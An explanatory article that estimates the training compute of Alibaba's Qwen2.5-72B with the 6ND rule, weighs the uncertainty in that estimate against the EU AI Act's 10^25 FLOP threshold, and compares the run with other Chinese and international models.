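# The training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and the scale of Chinese AI models in 2024

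## What is Qwen2.5-72B, and why count the operations used to train it?

Qwen2.5-72B is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. The Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released it as a free download on 19 September 2024. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training the model took about 7.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, or nearly 8 followed by 24 zeros. That is a little under 10^25, the threshold above which European Union law presumes that a model is among the most capable and places extra duties on its maker.

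### The September 2024 release

Alibaba presented Qwen2.5 at Apsara, its cloud division's yearly conference in Hangzhou. Alibaba (2024) counted more than 100 new models, most of them variants of a few. The core is a set of language models in seven sizes: 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training is the search for good values for them. Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion. The team offered each size as a base model and as an "instruct" version trained further to follow requests. It also offered quantized copies, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines.

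All seven are dense models, which use every parameter for every piece of text they process. Alibaba also built two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each piece of text. The parameters in use at any moment are called active parameters. Because they are a minority of the total, the model takes less computation to train and run than a dense model of the same total size.

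Alibaba did not release the parameters of Turbo and Plus. Customers use those two models through an API, which lets them send text to Alibaba's servers and get text back. The seven dense models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, also called weights. Open-weight models can have different licences. Alibaba released most of the seven sizes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but released the 72B model under a licence of its own.

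The 72B model was therefore the flagship of the models Alibaba gave away, but the company may have had a better or larger one. At the same conference, it unveiled an upgraded Qwen-Max, a closed model that it described as on par with other state-of-the-art systems. An estimate for Qwen2.5-72B covers only one training run and is not an upper limit on what Alibaba could do in 2024.

Qwen already had a following by then. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) counted 38 downloadable models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Chinese organisations had developed 12 of them, and the paper named Qwen as a notable example. By Alibaba's own count in September, users had downloaded Qwen models more than 40 million times since April 2023 and had built over 50,000 models from them.

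### From 7 to 18 trillion tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a body of text. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The pretraining data grew from 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2, which Alibaba released in June 2024, to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, 18 trillion tokens is about as much text as 135 million books of 100,000 words each.

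The Qwen team describes four changes in how it put the data together:

- It used instruct versions of Qwen2 to score candidate texts for quality, and kept or dropped them accordingly. The team reports that this worked better than its earlier filters, across several languages.
- It added the mathematics and code data that it had collected for two specialised models, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder.
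- It had the largest Qwen2 models write new training text, known as synthetic data, in mathematics, code and general knowledge. Other models then graded the output, and the team discarded the weaker part.
- It sorted web text by domain and changed the proportions. Online shopping, social media and entertainment take up a great deal of the web, much of it repetitive or machine-made, so the team cut their share. It raised the share of technology, science and academic research.

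The team used Qwen2 models in three of these four steps, so much of the data preparation for Qwen2.5 relied on the previous generation. The team has not released the data or given a breakdown of the 18 trillion tokens by source, so outsiders cannot check the total, and any calculation that starts from it relies on an unverified figure.

After pretraining, the team post-trained the model on roughly one million examples. They first trained it to imitate good answers, then adjusted it with methods that reward better answers over worse ones. A million examples is very little data next to the 18 trillion tokens used in pretraining, so pretraining accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic.

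### What the count is good for

Nearly all of that arithmetic is addition and multiplication. A single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, but here FLOP always means a count. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the training run that produced a model. It excludes experiments and failed runs, so it understates the computing used for the whole project.

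Operations cost money because they tie up expensive chips for weeks or months. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of a run of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, at December 2023 cloud prices. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, puts the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros. A run the size of Qwen2.5-72B's would cost somewhat less. Competing costs far more than one run. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba's cloud division, told the Apsara audience that it would cost billions or even tens of billions of dollars.

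Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. Developers can predict test scores from compute fairly well within one family of models, where the design and data stay much the same. The link is weaker across families because some developers get more out of each operation than others. Qwen2.5-72B is practically the same size as Qwen2-72B but was trained on 2.6 times as many tokens, so it took about 2.6 times the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* page, it solves 63 percent of a set of hard competition mathematics problems, up from 39 percent for Qwen2-72B. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose only from 41 to 49 percent. The team also changed the training data, adding mathematics in particular, and nobody outside Alibaba can separate the effect of more data from the effect of better data.

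Comparisons between companies are even harder. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score, on which Qwen2.5-72B ranked sixth of the 75 models tracked at its release. Its score of 127 is the same as those of an OpenAI model from August 2024 and a Google DeepMind model from September 2024, but the three may have taken different amounts of compute to train.

Compute is a loose measure, but it is attractive because outsiders can often work it out. For a dense language model, the number of operations depends almost entirely on the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and Alibaba published both. Epoch AI's guide to its methods, *Estimation*, also describes how to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, with an allowance for the time they spend waiting. The institute prefers to count operations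 directly where it can, since developers seldom publish how busy their chips were. The European Commission (2025) accepts both approaches in its guidelines on the AI Act. When developers publish neither set of facts, researchers have to rely on much rougher inference.

### The 10^25 threshold in EU law

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives this count legal consequences. It has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The harms that concern the Commission include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

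A provider whose model meets or will meet the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also test the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Open-weight models are not exempt from these duties. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, the extra duties end. The Commission can also place a model whose compute is below 10^25 in the class because of its capabilities or reach.

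A large part of the case for a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model is trained. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but developers reserve their chips well in advance and know roughly how large a training run will be. Acting early matters more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the parameters once people have downloaded them.

The case against a fixed threshold is that it becomes outdated. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run in the world uses 25 times as much compute as the largest two years earlier. Rahman and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that thresholds might have to rise to stay focused on the leading models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported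 that France and Germany later pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Act obliges the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary", which gives it considerable discretion.

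The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, as Qwen2.5-72B was, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

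The estimate of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP is 78 percent of the threshold, so if it is right, Qwen2.5-72B is not presumed to pose systemic risk. Its training compute is far above 10^23 FLOP, the level that the European Commission uses as a sign that a language model is general-purpose. However, Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the cumulative total. The Qwen team did both, and the estimate covers neither. How much they would add is unclear, because the team has not published how much text its older models generated.

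The same count also affects who is responsible for models that other people build on Qwen. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen2.5-72B, that would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost millions of dollars and is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

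### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI started in 2021, and much of the public discussion of training compute relies on its numbers. Its database is free to download and covers more than 3,500 models, the earliest from 1950. Entries give training compute, parameter count and training data size where these are known or can be estimated. They also include details such as hardware and cost, and notes on how staff arrived at each estimate.

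Three of its categories often come up in discussions of scale. "Large-scale" models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. "Frontier" models were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, so the threshold keeps rising. "Notable" models are chosen for their influence, and a model can qualify through a record test result, more than 1,000 citations, heavy use or historical importance.

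To find Chinese models for the 2024 survey, Rahman and colleagues searched Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for phrases such as "large AI model", and found many large models they had not known about. They also checked two Chinese-language leaderboards. Their method still depends on developers announcing their models, and they acknowledged that some laboratories may train large models in secret. The database is best read as a list of known training runs, and it underrepresents closed models because their makers publish so little.

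Epoch AI labels each entry by its uncertainty. A "Confident" record should be accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one to within a factor of about 30. Even the narrowest of these ranges is wide compared with Qwen2.5-72B's distance from the EU threshold, which the model would cross if the true figure were only 28 percent above the estimate.

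## How did Epoch AI reach 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and how far off could it be?

Epoch AI multiplied the model's 72.7 billion parameters by its 18 trillion training tokens, then by 6. Alibaba published the first two numbers, and the 6 is about how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. Researchers call this the 6ND rule, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

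### Where the 6 comes from

A language model is mostly a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each parameter in a layer connects one input number to one output number. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running total for the output, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Processing one token this way, called a forward pass, takes about 145 billion FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B.

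The model then predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error. To reduce the error, the software calculates how much it would change if each parameter changed slightly. It works from the last layer back to the first, which is called the backward pass. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the result for the inputs because they are the outputs of the layer before, which it processes next. Each of the two calculations again takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter.

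If W is a layer's grid of parameters and x is its input, the forward pass computes Wx. The backward pass receives an error signal g from the layer above and computes gxᵀ for the parameters and Wᵀg for the inputs. Each of these three products takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 6. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing, because it happens only once per batch of text and a batch usually contains millions of tokens.

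For Qwen2.5-72B the sum is:

6 × 72.7 billion × 18 trillion = 7.85 × 10^24 FLOP

The *Compute-intensive models* table in Epoch AI's database lists Qwen2.5-72B at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The entry for the instruct version gives 7.8516 × 10^24, from the same calculation with nothing added for post-training. Elsewhere, Epoch AI rounds the figure up to 7.9 × 10^24. It was still using that number in November 2026, and there is no sign that it has revised the estimate.

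### What the rule gets slightly wrong

The 6ND rule counts multiplications for every parameter, but some parameters are only looked up in a table. Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a list of 8,192 numbers, called an embedding, by finding the token's row in a table of about 152,000 rows. This lookup takes no multiplication, and Epoch AI counts it as zero FLOP in its layer-by-layer formulas. Qwen2.5-72B has 70.0 billion parameters outside its embeddings, and using that number lowers the total to 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP.

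That correction leaves out too much, however. The model also has an output table of the same size, which it does multiply by to turn the final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. Leaving out only the input table, which holds 1.25 billion parameters, gives 7.72 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2 percent below the original result.

Attention, by contrast, adds to the total. In this step, the model compares each token with the tokens before it and draws information from the relevant ones. The comparisons multiply numbers derived from the text by each other, not by parameters, so the 6ND rule leaves them out. The compute they require grows with the context length, the number of tokens the model can consider at once. The Qwen team used a context of 4,096 tokens for most of pretraining.

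The size of this omission can be calculated from the model's design, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Each head uses 128 numbers per token to compare tokens and another 128 to combine the results. By Epoch AI's formula, one layer needs 2 × 64 × 4,096 × (128 + 128), or 134 million FLOP, per token. All 80 layers need 10.7 billion FLOP, which adds 7.4 percent to the 145 billion in the forward pass. Including the backward pass triples both numbers, so the percentage stays the same. The 7.4 percent is an upper limit, because each token is compared only with earlier ones, which on average fill half the context. Software that skips the empty half cuts the addition to about 3.7 percent.

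With both corrections, the total is between 8.0 and 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, provided that the model really did process 18 trillion tokens.

Two later stages would add to that, but the team has not disclosed by how much. Near the end of pretraining, it lengthened the context to 32,768 tokens, at which attention can add up to 59 percent to the compute for each token. One trillion extra tokens at that length would raise the original sum by only about 9 percent, and by less if the team drew the long texts from the 18 trillion tokens already counted.

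Post-training probably matters less. If each of the million or so examples had filled the whole 32,768-token context, one pass through them would have come to 33 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the pretraining total. The team also used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is trained to produce more like the better ones. Each token that the model both generates and is trained on takes roughly 8 FLOP per parameter, 2 for generation and 6 for training. Adding 10 percent to the training compute would have taken more than a trillion such tokens.

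### "Up to" 18 trillion tokens

The token count is the weakest input. In its release announcement, the Qwen Team wrote that it had pretrained all the models on a dataset "encompassing up to 18 trillion tokens". This describes the dataset, whereas D in the formula is the number of tokens the 72B model processed. "Up to" could be loose wording for the size of the dataset, or could mean that some of the models were trained on less of it.

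The previous generation provides a precedent for the second reading. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the team built a 12-trillion-token dataset by relaxing its quality filter, but used it only for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters. The other dense models, including the 72B, trained on a better-filtered set of about 7 trillion tokens, partly because of training costs. If Qwen2.5-72B trained on the same share of its generation's largest dataset, it processed 10.5 trillion tokens and used 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40 percent below Epoch AI's figure.

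The full 18 trillion still seems more likely. The team says its data grew from 7 to 18 trillion tokens, and 7 trillion was the figure for the larger Qwen2 models. If "18 trillion" applied only to the smallest Qwen2.5 models, the team would more naturally have compared it with the 12 trillion used for the smallest Qwen2 model. But this is an inference from the wording of a product announcement.

The true token count could also be higher than 18 trillion if the team trained the model on some of the text more than once, since the formula counts every repeat. The model would have had to process 22.9 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, and there is no sign that it did.

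### What "Confident" means

Epoch AI labels its Qwen2.5-72B entry "Confident", which means the estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, from 2.6 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's technical documentation treats this range as a 90 percent confidence interval, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one in ten estimates with this label. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists this definition as an update to the original one.

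If errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an interval this wide would give Qwen2.5-72B roughly a one-in-three chance of being above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI names 33 models that it believes are above the threshold. It counts another 22 that it believes are below but cannot confidently rule out, some of them because their intervals include the threshold.

One in three is too high for this model, because the label is a broad category and doesn't measure the error in each entry. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data and definitions, explains that a "Confident" estimate needs specific technical details from reliable sources and a method that Epoch AI trusts. There is no narrower label for models whose developers state the exact compute, so they get the same label as models for which Epoch AI had to guess how efficiently the chips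 ran, a guess that can easily be wrong by half.

For Qwen2.5-72B, the parameter count is practically exact and the formula is off by a few percent. The token count is more likely to be too high than too low. Plausible readings of what Alibaba has published give a range of about 4.5 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, all below 10^25.

### A check against test scores

When developers publish neither model size nor data, Epoch AI uses another method, benchmark imputation, which infers a model's training compute from its test scores. It collects scores on many tests for models whose compute is known and, for each test, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. For a model with unknown compute, it finds the compute that corresponds to each score and takes the median. Because developers learn to get better performance from the same compute over time, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient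 as Meta's Llama 3 family.

To see how well this works, Epoch AI held out models whose compute it had already worked out, fitted the curves without them and compared the two figures:

| Model held out | Known compute (10^24 FLOP) | Imputed from scores (10^24 FLOP) | Imputed ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 | 15 | 1.9 |
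| Llama 3 405B | 38 | 26 | 0.7 |

Across all the models, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The error for Qwen2.5-72B is therefore typical of this method, although it wrongly puts the model above 10^25 FLOP. If Alibaba had not disclosed the size of the model and its dataset, Epoch AI might well have listed the model as above that threshold.

Epoch AI treated the 6ND figure as correct and used it to measure the error of the imputation. The test therefore provides little information about the error of the 6ND figure, and it cannot show that the higher figure reflects hidden compute. A run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would also have required about 34 trillion tokens for a model of this size, nearly twice the most the team claimed.

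Qwen2.5-72B scored as well as the fitted curves would predict for a model with about twice its compute. Better data could explain this, especially the added mathematics and code, since tests of those subjects are common. Training on material that resembles the tests could also explain it, because that raises scores without an equal gain in general ability. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

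### From operations to chips

Dividing the total by a chip's speed gives a sense of how large the total is. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. It has slower links between chips but the same peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses the same peak speed to convert compute into dollars.

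The share of that peak that a training run achieves is its utilisation, and Epoch AI puts the typical range at 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, the calculation is:

7.85 × 10^24 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 5.5 million chip-hours

At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H800s would take 23 days to perform 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The run would take 31 days at 30 percent utilisation and 18 days at 50 percent. With the same number of A800s, older chips that Nvidia had also adapted for China, it would take about 73 days at 40 percent.

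These are only illustrations, since Alibaba does not appear to have disclosed what hardware it used. The Qwen Team did not name any training hardware in its announcement, and Epoch AI left that field empty in its entry. So nobody outside the company can check the 6ND figure against chip-hours.

### When the two methods disagree

Meta's Llama 3.1-70B shows how much such a check could matter. It is a dense model of nearly the same size as Qwen2.5-72B, and Meta published both the number of training tokens and the chip-hours. In *Compute-intensive models*, the 6ND rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware method starts from 7 million H100-hours and gives 9.98 × 10^24, 58 percent more. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean of the two, 7.9 × 10^24.

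The hardware figure assumes 40 percent utilisation, which Epoch AI based on the 38 to 43 percent that Meta reported for its 405B model. The two methods would agree if utilisation were about 25 percent, which is below the usual range. Meta's total may also include chip time used outside the main run.

The entry for Llama 3.3, a later Meta model, shows how sensitive the result is to that assumption. Epoch AI again used 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 7 million chip-hours, but this time assumed 30 percent utilization. This lowered the hardware estimate to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the recorded average to 6.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because the 6ND rule needs no such assumption.

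The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. Epoch AI's records list slightly more compute for Llama 3.1-70B than for Qwen2.5-72B, but applying the 6ND rule to both gives Qwen2.5-72B 25 percent more. Epoch AI used the lower Llama figure, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, when it tested its benchmark method. If an estimate from Qwen2.5-72B's chip-hours exceeded the 6ND figure by the same proportion as one from Meta's chip-hours, it would come to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold.

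## Where did it rank among the largest training runs of 2024, and what has passed it since?

By Epoch AI's estimates, Qwen2.5-72B used more training compute than any other open-weight model that a Chinese developer released in 2024. A few closed Chinese models probably used more, and the largest American models certainly did. The first Chinese open-weight model to pass it, by a simple count of training compute, was probably DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026.

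### Chinese open-weight models of 2024

*Compute-intensive models* uses several methods to estimate compute, so the table below also shows estimates from the 6ND rule alone, where N is the number of active parameters. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Model (developer, month) | Active parameters | Tokens | Epoch AI's estimate | 6ND alone | Epoch AI's method | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
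| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, September) | 72.7B | 18T | 7.8 | 7.9 | 6ND | Confident |
| TeleChat2-115B (China Telecom, September) | 115B | 10T | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6ND | Unverified |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December) | 37B of 671B | 14.8T | 4.56 | 3.3 | Chip-hours | Confident |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba, September) | 32.5B | 18T | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6ND | Confident |
| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent, November) | 52B of 389B | 7T | 3.5 | 2.2 | Tencent's formula | Confident |
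| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba, June) | 72.7B | 7T | 3.0 | 3.1 | 6ND | Confident |

The order from third place down depends on how compute is estimated. Tencent published its own formula for mixture-of-experts models, which comes to about 9.6 FLOP per active parameter per token, instead of the 6 in the 6ND rule. Epoch AI used Tencent's formula for Hunyuan-Large because the result was closer to a chart in Tencent's paper. Under the 6ND rule, Hunyuan-Large drops to last place, although it has more than five times as many total parameters as Qwen2-72B.

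DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known rival. Multiplying 6 FLOP per parameter per token by its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI bases its higher estimate on the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported. It assumed a peak of 1.513 × 10^15 operations per second because DeepSeek trained the model at 8-bit precision. At 30 percent utilisation, this gives 4.56 × 10^24 FLOP. At 50 percent, which Epoch AI treats as the upper bound, it gives 7.59 × 10^24, just below the figure for Qwen2.5-72B.

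That bound depends on which peak speed is used for the H800. The chip's 8-bit peak is about twice its 16-bit peak, or 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and 50 percent utilisation of that would give 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The count is a better reason to rank DeepSeek-V3 lower, because DeepSeek published both inputs, and even Tencent's formula would raise it only to 5.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also supports the lower figure. It puts DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 6.1 × 10^23 that Epoch AI estimates for the further training to the counted figure for V3 gives about the same total.

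Qwen2.5-72B probably ranks first, but TeleChat2-115B is a more serious contender. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, released it one day after Qwen2.5. By the same arithmetic, its training compute is 12 percent below Qwen2.5-72B's, though Epoch AI marks the entry "Unverified" instead of giving it a confidence level. Alibaba gives Qwen2.5-72B's training data only as "up to 18 trillion" tokens. If the model processed fewer than about 15.8 trillion, TeleChat2 used more compute. At 10.5 trillion, the low reading of Alibaba's phrase, TeleChat2 used 1.5 times as much.

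The ranking also needs a rule for derivatives, which developers make by training an existing model further. A derivative's total includes the compute of its base model, so if derivatives counted, anyone could outrank Qwen2.5-72B by training it a little more. The added compute is usually small; training Qwen2.5-72B on 200 billion more tokens would add about 1 percent. Epoch AI's database lists some derivatives separately, including three vision models that Nvidia built on Qwen2-72B. They are listed as American models with about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP each, though nearly all of that compute was used by Alibaba to train the base model. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP does not count derivatives separately, and by that rule Qwen2.5-72B and everything built on it are one entry.

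### Closed Chinese models with higher estimates

Epoch AI places three closed Chinese models of 2024 above Qwen2.5-72B in training compute. Two are from Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, and one is from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Each estimate depends on information its developer did not publish.

The highest estimate is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, from August 2024. Epoch AI imputed it from test scores, a method that overestimated Qwen2.5-72B's compute by a factor of 1.9. The same error would put GLM-4-Plus at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, still more than double Qwen2.5-72B. The imputed figure would have to be 4.6 times too high for GLM-4-Plus to have used less compute than Qwen2.5-72B. An error that large is unusual, but the method was off by the same factor for DeepSeek-V2.

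Epoch AI estimated that training ByteDance's Doubao-pro, from October 2024, took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, by multiplying 500 billion parameters by 8.35 trillion tokens and by 6. The parameter count comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese site for investors, which described a model of that size as still in training. The token count comes from a claim that ByteDance had 500 terabytes of data and used about a tenth of it, which Epoch AI converted at 167 million tokens per gigabyte. *Compute-intensive models* labels the result "Speculative". The same number is labeled "High-precision" in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, apparently because it was calculated from parameter and token counts. "Speculative" is the better description, given the sources of those counts.

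GLM-4, which Zhipu released in January 2024, has the firmest of the three estimates. Zhipu said it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens but did not give a size. Epoch AI used an outside guess of 200 billion parameters, which gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Zhipu's earlier flagship had 130 billion parameters, and Zhipu's paper implies that GLM-4 was larger. With 130 billion parameters, GLM-4 would have taken 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure for Qwen2.5-72B. So if GLM-4 was a dense model and larger than its predecessor, it took more compute than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out eight months later.

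Qwen2.5-72B was the largest Chinese training run of 2024 only if all three estimates are too high, by factors of at least 4.6, 3.2 and 1.5. Other runs that nobody has estimated may also have been larger, including Alibaba's own closed Qwen-Max. ByteDance had the hardware to train at this scale. In February 2024, its engineers described a system of 12,288 Nvidia A100 chips that sustained 2.17 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a run the size of Qwen2.5-72B's would take six weeks.

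"Largest Chinese open-weight model of 2024" is a much safer claim than one that includes closed models, which can be large without anyone outside the company knowing their size. Outsiders can check the parameter count of an open-weight model, and the developers of all six models in the table published a token count. A large open-weight release is also hard to miss, because developers publish these models for others to use.

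### Runs outside China

The largest runs elsewhere were several times bigger, and the best evidence for this comes from other open-weight models.

| Model (developer, month) | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Multiple of Qwen2.5-72B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia, June 2024) | 18 | 2.3 | Counted |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 21 | 2.7 | Inferred from hardware and training time |
| Grok-2 (xAI, August 2024) | 30 | 3.8 | Inferred from company statements |
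| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, July 2024) | 38 | 4.8 | Counted, and stated by Meta |
| Grok-3 (xAI, February 2025) | 464 | 59 | Inferred from hardware and company statements |

The comparison with Llama 3.1-405B is the most reliable because Meta published the model's total training compute, and 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives the same figure. Nvidia also published the size and token count of Nemotron-4. Both companies released their models' weights, so Qwen2.5-72B was at best third among the open-weight models of 2024 worldwide. Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral AI, would push it to fourth, but this is less certain because Epoch AI inferred that model's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from its likely training cluster and a test score.

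GPT-4 was 18 months old when Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4's training compute is 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so even the low end is slightly above Qwen2.5-72B. The imputed figures for the best closed American models of mid-2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are both a little under 4 × 10^25. The figure for GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small, cheap model, is 7.4 × 10^24, with a wide interval of 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.05 × 10^25. If that figure is right, Alibaba's largest open model took about as much compute to train as GPT-4o mini.

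An error in either of Epoch AI's Grok estimates could carry over to the other. Epoch AI based its Grok-2 estimate on xAI's comparisons with GPT-4 and Grok-3, and its Grok-3 estimate partly on xAI's statement that Grok-3 took around 15 times the compute of Grok-2. For Grok-3, it also had the training time and the size of the cluster, 100,000 H100 chips. It labels the Grok-3 estimate "Confident". Even if the true figure were a third of the estimate, Grok-3 would have taken about 20 times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B.

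### The Chinese ranking in 2025 and 2026

Alibaba's next generation, Qwen3, came close to Qwen2.5-72B's training compute in April 2025. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion training tokens, twice as many as for Qwen2.5. The 6ND rule gives 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest dense model, which has 32.8 billion parameters, and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the flagship, a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters.

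Other developers have published the same two inputs: Moonshot AI in *Kimi K2* (2025), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University in *GLM-5* (2026), and DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The last column gives the training compute estimated from these inputs with the 6ND rule.

| Model | Report | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32B of 1T | 15.5T | 3.0 |
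| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40B of 744B | 28.5T | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13B of 284B | 32T | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49B of 1.6T | 33T | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16B of 552B | 45T | at most 4.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the first model in this group to exceed 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, by 24 percent. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) dates its release to 24 April 2026, 19 months after Qwen2.5. It was also DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3, which all the models in between had used, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Those updates could take little extra compute. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained the model on another 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to a more efficient form of attention, which adds about 6 percent to V3's training compute.

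GLM-5 may have passed Qwen2.5-72B two months before V4-Pro did. The 6ND rule puts its training compute 13 percent below that of Qwen2.5-72B, but the rule leaves out attention, and Zhipu extended the context from about 4,000 to 200,000 tokens during a later stage of training. Tencent's formula would give 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-5. Tencent fitted that formula to its own design, so the result shows only that a 13 percent gap is too small to establish which model used more compute.

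Kimi K2.6, a successor to Kimi K2 released before V4-Pro, is another possible exception. It is about the same total size as K2. If it also has 32 billion active parameters, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens in all to match Qwen2.5-72B's compute, more than two and a half times as many as K2. Huawei's Pangu Ultra passed Qwen2.5-72B in 2025, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch AI estimated from its parameters and training tokens. But Huawei does not appear to have offered the model's parameters for download.

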